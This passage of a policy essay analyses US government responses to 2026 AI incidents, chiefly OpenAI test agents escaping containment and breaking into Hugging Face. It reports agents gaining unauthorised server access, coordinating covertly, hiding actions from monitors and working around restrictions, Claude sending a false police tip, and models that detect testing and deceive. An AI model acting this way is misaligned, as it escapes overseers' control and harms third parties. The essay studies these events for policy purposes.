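- **Shutdown capability:** DHS would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.
- **Reports:** Companies would have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to DHS.
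- **Emergency orders:** After an incident, DHS could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. It would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
- **Fines:** A company could pay up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

A company could ask DHS to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

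Four kinds of incident would allow DHS to issue an order. In one, a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three require no deaths or damage: a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides an action or capability from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"). California's SB 53 usually has a higher threshold for reporting an incident.

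The trader's $2 million robbery would fall far below the damage threshold, but it might count as a loss of control. The bill therefore mainly targets misalignment, though one provision addresses misuse by requiring companies to be able to suspend the account of any user who seemed likely to break the law, such as the thief.

The bill might not have covered the intrusion that its sponsors used to promote it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and one of the models was unreleased. DHS could argue that the test exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. OpenAI also might not be able to rely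 on one model being unreleased, because the agent ran partly on a GPT model, according to Roll Call.

Even if the bill had been in force and had applied, a shutdown order would have come too late, because OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after it had ended.

The bill was drafted before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted. The intrusion therefore cannot have prompted the bill, but it may have drawn attention to it. Like Kefauver's drug bill before the thalidomide disaster, the bill had already been written when an event made it seem urgent.

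Lieu also explained the problem with a simple example in an op-ed on his office's website. He imagined giving his son $4 to buy milk that now costs $5. The son comes home without milk, and "does not rob a bank to close the gap." Lieu argued that an agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense. The example resembles the case of the trader's agent. It also avoids both misreadings that Krueger described, because a lack of common sense is neither a rebellion nor an ordinary software bug.

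Other supporters compared the models to criminals. Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted a commentary arguing that a human who had done the same thing would have committed a felony. The comparison makes the harm easy to understand, but it leaves out the intent that hacking laws require.

By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, and their party will control the House from January. If the bill fails before then, he will be able to reintroduce it with more influence over the agenda.

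The federal government already had one way to take a model offline. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. Export controls suit concerns about who might use a model, but they are a poor fit when an American company loses control of its own test.

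### Letters to OpenAI and more bills

The White House's first known reaction to OpenAI's announcement was mild. An official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news story posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican who had chaired the hearing on the Claude Code espionage campaign, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how companies could make their test environments more secure (Ogles, 2026). He also repeated Hugging Face's complaint that safety filters can hinder defenders. He closed by saying he looked forward to "working with industry", so he was treating OpenAI more as a source of expertise than as a culprit.

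In August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic with a combined 51 signatures, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI for its logs, raised the possibility of negligence, and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by pointing to material it had already published. In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Casar called the reply "insufficient" and said the company still had not released the logs.

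A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also dates from July 23. It would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, drew it from a broader draft they had published in June, so it was not a reaction to Hugging Face either.

Two House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for using AI agents securely. As described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the bill focuses on organizations that deploy agents. It would do less about developers that lose control of a model during a test. Axios judged that Washington had been slow to respond to the summer's incidents.

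Senators proposed stronger measures, but none had a date for a vote. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three other proposals in mid-September: Kennedy's kill switch bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

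By the end of September, the bipartisan talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was negotiating with, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that they had not yet reached a deal.

Legislators repeatedly disagreed over whether federal law should override state AI laws, a dispute that had little to do with misalignment. The Senate draft would have overridden them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal rules. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws,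 but there was no corresponding bill text by the end of the month. Congress had been arguing over state AI laws long before July, and the argument would probably have slowed a bill about criminal misuse of AI too. The lack of a law is therefore weak evidence that legislators did not care about misalignment.

### The Senate investigation

On September 10, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, was investigating OpenAI's handling of the intrusion. His letter to Altman gave two reasons that are easy to confuse.

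New evidence emerged about what OpenAI had known. The August accounts had already shown that in May, staff saw unauthorized messages between agents. By June 26, according to the letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), the agents had also gained administrator access to a server that stored software. Between July 4 and July 7, OpenAI's leaders had the compromised server rebuilt and approved restarting the tests, without understanding what the agents had been doing.

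If Hawley's account is right, OpenAI restarted the tests only days before the intrusion began. He called this "reckless" and found what OpenAI knew more alarming than the agents' behavior. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reported that he also accused the company of redacting important details. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to TechSpot.

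The other reason was that AI researchers had begun warning publicly about extinction. Hawley mentioned three such researchers from Anthropic that same week. According to CyberScoop, he said he would look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" alongside the hacking.

Hawley sent his letter fifty days after OpenAI's announcement but only two weeks after the company's technical report. This timing resembles the pattern from older accidents, in which people react strongly to a company once they learn that it ignored warnings. But the researchers' warnings came in the same two weeks, and Congress is usually away for most of August, so either could also explain the delay.

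On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent Altman a separate letter. The Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had first disclosed, in which they hijacked public websites to coordinate. Blumenthal was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted outside auditors and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception.

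Both senators blamed OpenAI for the intrusion but did not suggest that the company wanted it to happen. Unlike the subpoenas from Alabama and California, a letter did not legally compel OpenAI to answer.

### The hearing on rogue AI

On September 29, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called for a different kind of inquiry. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argued that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Such an inquiry can do its work without finding one guilty party, as the Three Mile Island commission did. Hawley's letter was mostly about what OpenAI's leaders knew and when. That approach is better for assigning blame but would show less about whether other companies' tests could fail in the same way.

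Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title combines the two vocabularies that had competed in July, one of rogue machines and the other of attacks to defend against. Evidently, an event could count as a homeland security matter without a human enemy.

Hawley was unsure whether AI would drive humanity extinct and worried more about cyberattacks by agents. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it." He also objected to the companies' lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law.

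Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards, under which a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it meant no harm. This would help the customers of the bank that the trader's agent robbed more than it would help Hugging Face, the victim of an internal test.

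Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack. It could close the legal gap that protects OpenAI from a hacking charge, but that would depend largely on whether prosecutors still had to prove recklessness or some other mental state.

The witnesses did not all want the same thing:

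- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. For serious injuries and deaths, he proposed strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, wanted developers to give independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development. He also wanted models to keep a written record of their reasoning that people can read.
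- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they spend on alignment and control.
- Chris Painter of METR called for more public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents.

Ohm's proposals are about who pays after an attack, while the other three are mainly about detecting misbehaving systems sooner. Kokotajlo expected the problem to grow, because AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies and future groups of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Hobbhahn warned that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, and could become "competent schemers".

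In 2024, a LessWrong commenter predicted that officials would care about AI systems that attack things, and much less about a model that tried to escape and failed. At the hearing, the senators discussed the intrusion as an attack even though they knew nobody had ordered it, which supports the first part of the prediction. The hearing does not test the second part, because the models had escaped and had also attacked someone.

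### The White House

President Trump's public statements in these months did not follow the congressional debate closely, and they did not all point the same way.

On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He was probably responding to the researchers' warnings that Hawley had cited, rather than to the intrusion, because the warnings were only days old and the intrusion had been public for two months. A person can dismiss extinction fears and still think AI agents are a security problem. Hawley held roughly that view, though he did not call the fears a hoax.

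On September 30, the day of the Senate hearing, the heads of leading AI companies visited Trump. LaCasse reports that several of them signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which sets out a voluntary testing program. Four days later, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The timing suggests that the task force had more to do with the company talks and the wider alarm in September than with any one incident. Trump's choice of an intelligence official fits the administration's habit of treating AI as a national security matter.

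In early November, around the midterm elections, Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. The remark mostly addressed regulation in general, which candidates in both parties had raised during the campaign. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because he had not committed to how strong the guardrails should be.

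Trump's tone softened between September and November. Crediting the Hugging Face intrusion with this change would be a mistake, because his harshest remark came after the intrusion, and an election, a public campaign by researchers and a meeting with the companies all came between that remark and the milder ones. None of the statements required an AI developer to do anything.

### OpenAI's pause

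The companies took the strongest immediate measures. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had announced a shorter list of restrictions in August, when it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks.

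The September incident seems to have been much less serious than the one in July, since OpenAI reported only limited internet access, but the response was much stronger. OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days, whereas in June staff had let a test continue despite suspicious activity.

OpenAI likely paused because of its experience of the July incident and because it was under pressure. The pause overlapped with Blumenthal's deadline and the Senate hearing, and two states had by then subpoenaed the company. OpenAI's account is not enough to separate these motives. Whatever the motive, the pause is evidence against Gwern's expectation that people get used to small failures, at least inside one company and for a few months.

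OpenAI also made lasting changes. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system is in effect a kill switch for internal work, which Lieu's bill might not cover because it exempts testing. But OpenAI decides when to use the switch and could remove it without asking anyone, whereas a company that defied a DHS order would risk a fine of $20 million a day.

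### When the police were the victims

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

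In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

In this case the police were the injured party. Once Anthropic came forward, they knew which company and model were responsible, but they could still do little except complain. Laws against false reports generally apply to people who know their statements are false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

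This is easy to overstate, since a person who sent one false tip that went straight to spam would probably not have faced a manhunt either. The case is more useful as an example of how harm can go unrecognized. Before Anthropic came forward, the police had no reason to think that the unwanted message came from an AI company's test. If the tip had named an innocent person and seemed plausible, detectives might have spent weeks on it without learning its source.

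The police objected to the delay, which suggests they wanted early disclosure, roughly what Painter and Kokotajlo had asked Congress for nine days earlier. Early disclosure would let a victim limit the damage whether or not anyone was to blame.

### Message tests with the Hugging Face story

The best evidence on how ordinary people reacted to the intrusion comes from research designed to find a persuasive message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious held the first round on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

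Both rounds tested arguments for rules on AI safety. The scripts began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and then raised the possibility of catastrophe. In the first round, the argument about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who heard it no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and many were "horrified".

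Most of the participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before they arrived, although it had been in the news for weeks and OpenAI had admitted responsibility before either round began. An event can therefore dominate discussion among AI specialists and lead to a bill in Congress without most voters hearing about it.

The story reminded people of films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The script had encouraged this by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The evidence from these groups suggests that comparing a danger to science fiction does not have to make people take it less seriously. Krueger and Byrnes worried that it would, and perhaps it does when a warning is only an argument. Because the break-in was real, people seem to have meant that something like the films had happened, rather than that the danger was fictional.

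The findings are less informative about support for regulation. Participants in the first round already backed six policies, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" The Hugging Face story may have given people a new reason for a position they already held.

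There are good reasons to treat even the main result as a hint:

- The summary names no sponsor and gives no number of participants.
- Focus groups are not a representative sample of the country.
- Engagious changed several parts of the script between rounds. It also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing.
- Participants heard a prepared account of the incident together with proposed remedies. Someone who saw a headline about it would have had neither.

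The last point also limits what the tests can show about Elmore's claim that a warning shot will confuse an unprepared public. These participants knew little beforehand and quickly understood the danger, but the script prepared them to do so.

Engagious also did not compare misalignment with misuse. Its list of future dangers included people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. The Hugging Face story made the whole list more believable, though it was an example of only the last danger. If that result holds up, a misalignment incident might also increase support for measures against misuse.

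### What the national polls can show

National polls from the same summer are larger and more careful, but they are poor evidence about the intrusion, mainly because of their dates.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults between June 16 and July 19. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The survey closed two days before OpenAI identified its models as the source of the break-in at Hugging Face. A few people who answered in the last four days might have heard about the break-in, but none could have known that it was a case of misalignment.

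The 68% therefore reflects opinion beforehand. The figure was already 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. The overall figure had been 65% in February and March, a difference that could be due to chance.

Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas moved much more, rising from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, well outside the margin of error. This rise came before the intrusion, so a jump of that size in an August poll would not by itself show that the intrusion had changed opinion.

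Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults from July 5 to August 1, so some answered before OpenAI's announcement and others after it. In the survey, 59% wanted the government to regulate AI strictly because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Republicans (57%) were nearly as likely as Democrats (62%) to want strict rules. The researchers recruited people through an online market research company instead of drawing a random sample, then adjusted the results to match the population.

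Half of the respondents said they were worried about AI. The share who said they were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Anger is the most relevant reaction, given the research on outrage, but it rose over more than a year and a half, and concerns about AI's effects on jobs, schools and electricity bills may have contributed. Rutgers could compare responses from before and after July 21, though the two groups of respondents might differ in other ways.

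Neither set of published results compares hostile use of AI with loss of control. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on privacy, children's safety, jobs and several other things, and 69% of respondents expected it to harm privacy and data security. They may have been thinking of hackers, companies that collect data, or an AI agent that leaks it by mistake.

Annenberg can measure changes in opinion because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. A third round with the same people would show whether those who had heard about the intrusion changed their minds more than those who had not. It would not prove that the intrusion caused any difference, since people who follow AI news would also have heard the researchers' warnings in September.

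## Comparing the responses by speed, force and target

A government can respond strongly to an AI incident without doing anything about AI, for example by punishing a hostile state or telling hospitals to fix their software. To compare responses to misuse and misalignment, it helps to ask separately how soon officials acted, whether anyone had to obey them, and whose behavior they were trying to change.

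### What a warning shot needs

The essay that predicted the backlash from an AI attack would be directed at a hostile state also contains a general framework for judging warning shots. Its authors, who published it on LessWrong in the second half of 2026, want to halt the development of AI more intelligent than people. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against that danger, so even a very large response can fail by this standard.

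Five of the framework's criteria concern the event itself, which should be likely, early enough to allow a reaction, visceral, sudden and unexpected. The other three concern what people make of it:

- **Attribution:** People believe that AI caused the event.
- **Backlash:** The event makes people hostile to further AI development instead of more eager for it.
- **Response availability:** Someone has a well-formed policy ready and is well placed to promote it.

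People may not attribute an event to AI even when everyone notices it. In July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. When the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so people had no particular reason to blame it.

A disaster can make AI look more necessary, which makes backlash less likely. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to help detect and treat the next one. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the developer of a model that a terrorist had tricked into helping could argue that the model was too dumb to notice the trick, and that the solution was a smarter one. That argument is less convincing when the model itself misbehaved, though developers can still make a version of it. OpenAI now uses its strongest models to test whether the barriers around its training runs hold.

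The framework does not grade events on whether a policy was ready, since that depends on preparation more than on the event. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that an incident makes a policy easier to win support for, because advocates can ask governments to respond to "demonstrated failures" instead of a possible future. The FRONTIER Act was ready, since its sponsors had published a draft before the Hugging Face intrusion. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would essentially turn existing state rules on safety frameworks and incident reports into federal law. But the Act has not passed, so having a policy ready is not enough.

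The paper applies its criteria to pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. It lists an AI that escapes human control only as a subject for later study. Its pessimism therefore rests mainly on misuse and military technology, and is weak evidence of how people would react to misalignment.

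### When a hostile state absorbs the anger

The displaced-anger argument depends on timing. A state would probably attack another country's power or water during a wider crisis, when people there would be focused on an enemy and have little energy for debating how companies develop AI. Their government would want better AI for defense. The attack would therefore have a very clear culprit and draw a strong response, but that response could leave AI development alone or even speed it up.

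The paper allows for an exception if attacks kept disrupting daily life. People might then stop believing that AI defenses could keep up with AI attacks, and turn against the technology.

A theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, provides a partial test. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tampered tool. In September, another engineer interviewed for a fake job, met the supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two developers' systems. They stole about $6.3 billion on October 29.

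Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea. It also asked exchanges and other cryptocurrency businesses to block transactions from a list of addresses (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The Secret Service said that within minutes of the attack it had started working with the industry to freeze the money (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Several platforms replied that they were decentralized and couldn't stop anyone's transactions. North Korea denied responsibility.

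These measures targeted the thieves and companies that might handle the money, not AI developers. In a LinkedIn post that Greig quotes, the former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser wrote that the theft mattered to everyone because North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons program. Binance, whose AI tool the hackers had hijacked, planned to invest more in AI that detects attacks. These responses all fit the displaced-anger argument.

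This is weak support, though, because AI was a small part of the theft. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The laundering moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the analysis firm Elliptic thought even this looked more like ordinary automation under human supervision than the work of an AI agent. The lack of anger at AI developers may simply mean that people had little reason to be angry at them.

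The Claude Code espionage campaign is a better test in that respect. Claude did most of the hacking, yet lawmakers blamed China and put no restrictions on Anthropic. But the campaign did little visible harm, so there was little anger to displace. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a negligent developer heavily even when a man had ordered the robbery. People reading a story can blame everyone at once, but politicians have limited time, and they take less political risk at home by condemning a foreign enemy than by regulating a large American company. They may therefore be more prone to displacement than the public.

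### A dangerous ability without a culprit

In late 2026, the US government responded to an AI danger that had not harmed anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The framework had listed AI that breaks encryption among the possible warning shots to study.

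The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes that report, saying the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it was unclear whether every company had complied.

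The NSA has disputed these reports, saying on December 8 that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be partly right, since pausing one line of research would not necessarily slow AI in general. In their statement, the companies describe tighter security and restricted access to the findings, and endorse the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They do not mention a request to pause.

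The government's public advice concerned encryption, not AI development. On December 2, three agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

If the reports are accurate, fear of an ability was enough for officials to ask AI companies to stop part of their research. No known federal response to the Hugging Face intrusion went that far. The need for a culprit does not easily explain the request, because it was not a response to an attack.

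However, VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. They may have found the discovery alarming partly because they could easily imagine who would misuse it. An equally worrying sign of misalignment, such as a model that hides its abilities from its developer, doesn't suggest a familiar enemy. The NSA also had a more direct reason to act, since it is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks.

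VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Washington may therefore have done more about AI than it has done publicly. The reasons for holding those models back are secret, so some of those reasons could have involved misalignment.

### Eight cases side by side

The eight cases in the table below run from July 2025 to December 2026. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos model and the cryptographic weaknesses, are not incidents, because they involved only a feared ability. Replit's deleted database is missing because it affected a single customer. The entries follow these rules:

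- **Culprit:** the party that officials, or the company that reported the incident, publicly blamed.
- **Delay:** the time from when the case became public to the first letter, alert, order or investigation by any government. Denials and promises to monitor the situation don't count, and neither do bills that legislators drafted beforehand.
- **Most binding action:** the strongest known measure that someone had to obey or could not avoid. Pending lawsuits don't count.
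- **Target:** whoever the measures were meant to stop or change.

The delay for Hugging Face starts on July 21, when OpenAI took responsibility, because officials who acted earlier would have been responding to a suspected attacker. For Mythos, it starts in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a project to get ahead of the cybersecurity crisis that such models could cause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an article by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marking their book's first anniversary, recounts the announcement.

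| Case | Harm | Named culprit | Delay | Most binding action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic Grok posts | Offensive posts | xAI | 1 day | Some content blocked in Turkey | xAI |
| Claude Code espionage | A handful of organizations breached | Chinese state-sponsored group | 13 days | None known | China |
| Sexualized Grok images | Intimate images made without consent | Users and xAI | Days | Grok blocked in two countries | xAI and users |
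| Mexican breach | Records on much of the population stolen | None | No action known | None known | None |
| Mythos | None | None | About 2 months | Orders to federal agencies | Agencies, hackers and, voluntarily, developers |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Private code copied | OpenAI | 10 days | State subpoenas | OpenAI |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion stolen | North Korean group | 1–2 days | About $2.85 billion frozen | Hackers and cryptocurrency companies |
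| Cryptographic weaknesses | None | None | Acted before publicity | None confirmed | Network operators and, reportedly, developers |

The Binance row is an example of how the rules apply. The theft took place on October 29 and was public by October 30. The FBI named North Korea on October 31, so the delay was one or two days. The delay would be zero by the Secret Service's account, but that work was not public at the time. The FBI's request to block transactions was not binding. Binance said about $2.85 billion was frozen. The thieves could not avoid the freeze, though companies carried out much of it. The row covers only the first week, and later measures could change it.

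In these cases, whom officials blamed had a clearer effect on whom they targeted than on how forcefully they responded. Officials who blamed a foreign state acted against its hackers or tried to help defenders, while those who blamed a company put pressure on it. The table's only binding measures against AI developers followed the two Grok incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion, and two of those three cases were malfunctions or misalignment.

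Speed depended more on whether an institution already had a routine than on whether the incident was misuse or misalignment. Turkish courts often blocked online content, and the FBI had blamed the same North Korean group for earlier thefts. House Republicans working on homeland security sent letters about the Claude Code campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion after similar delays of 13 and 10 days. The lack of a human attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion does not seem to have slowed them down.

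These comparisons are fragile. Counting the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23 but had drafted earlier, would shorten the Hugging Face delay to two days. The cases are also well known partly because of the responses they drew. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of who or what was to blame from the effects of everything else that varied.

### Other explanations for the differences

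**Size of harm** only partly explains the responses. The intruder in Mexico took records on a large part of the population, and no agency is known to have acted against anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion did modest damage but led to subpoenas, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit. Size may still matter when other factors are similar. North Korean hackers had stolen large sums before, but the Binance theft was nearly half of what they are suspected of stealing since 2021, and the exchange had to close for several days.

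**Novelty** fits the evidence better. North Korea was already responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks, so even a record theft was a familiar problem with known remedies. The Hugging Face intrusion was new. Anthropic disclosed three similar intrusions nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and they drew less attention, as one would expect if the novelty was wearing off. But they also did less harm, and Anthropic had found and reported them itself. If novelty is the main reason for the strong response to the Hugging Face intrusion, later misalignment incidents of the same size will draw weaker responses.

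The developer's **nationality** probably influenced the responses to Grok. The governments that ordered blocks or takedowns were all outside the United States, where xAI is based, while the US federal government did little. A government can more easily block a foreign company's product than one its own economy depends on. Nationality can't explain why California sued OpenAI, which is based there. The table includes only American AI developers, so it can't be used to test Schneier's suggestion that a Chinese model would have caused a crisis.

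**Lobbying** could make responses to misalignment look weaker even if officials were equally worried about both dangers. AI companies have good reasons to resist rules on how they develop models but few to resist a crackdown on hackers. Their lobbying would then push governments to target culprits outside the industry, as the attributability asymmetry also predicts. But objections from people close to the industry can weaken measures against misuse too. For example, the testing plan in Trump's June order became shorter and voluntary after David Sacks objected.

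**The election year** may have increased attention to the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI's announcement came less than four months before the midterms. But the public had other worries about AI. When Fortune (2026) tried in September to explain why a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction had spread further than earlier ones, it cited data centers and jobs as well as the intrusion, in which an AI did what would be a crime for a person. The election also delayed action, because senators postponed committee work on AI safety until after it. The Binance theft happened five days before the vote, when politicians had little time for anything else.

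Researchers could test some of these explanations by comparing how different governments responded to the same incident. If officials in several countries investigated OpenAI over Hugging Face, for example, American elections and lobbying in Washington would be less likely explanations. To test the effect of novelty, researchers could compare responses to the first incident of its kind with responses to later ones that did similar harm.

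### Acting before a disaster

An essay from August 2026 argues that governments don't need a deadly warning shot to act on AI, because leaders who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war with a rival power. In the essay's view, an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too, and might come without any smaller disaster first. The essay therefore rejects the comparison with past dangers, such as unsafe drugs or aircraft, that people who expect a warning shot usually make. Politicians could safely ignore those dangers until the public forced them to act.

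The essay's main historical example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had set one off. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. The example shows that leaders can take a danger seriously without a disaster happening first. But the American government's first response was to build the bomb, and the two countries then spent decades in an arms race. Leaders who fear AI in a rival's hands could also decide to build it faster.

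A reader replied that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The reader said people find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. The reader thought a vivid warning could be fictional, and recommended detailed scenarios, films and perhaps a video game.

Engagious's focus groups support the first part of this reply, since the script about the Hugging Face intrusion worked better than the one with executives' warnings. They give less support to the idea that fiction can have the same effect. Participants already knew films about rogue machines, but many took the danger seriously only after hearing about a real break-in.

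The government's response to the cryptographic weaknesses shows that some officials will act on a technical finding without a vivid event. But the NSA employs people who can judge the mathematics, and the harm of losing government secrets is obvious. Few legislators could assess evidence of misalignment themselves, and no federal agency has a comparable duty to watch for it.
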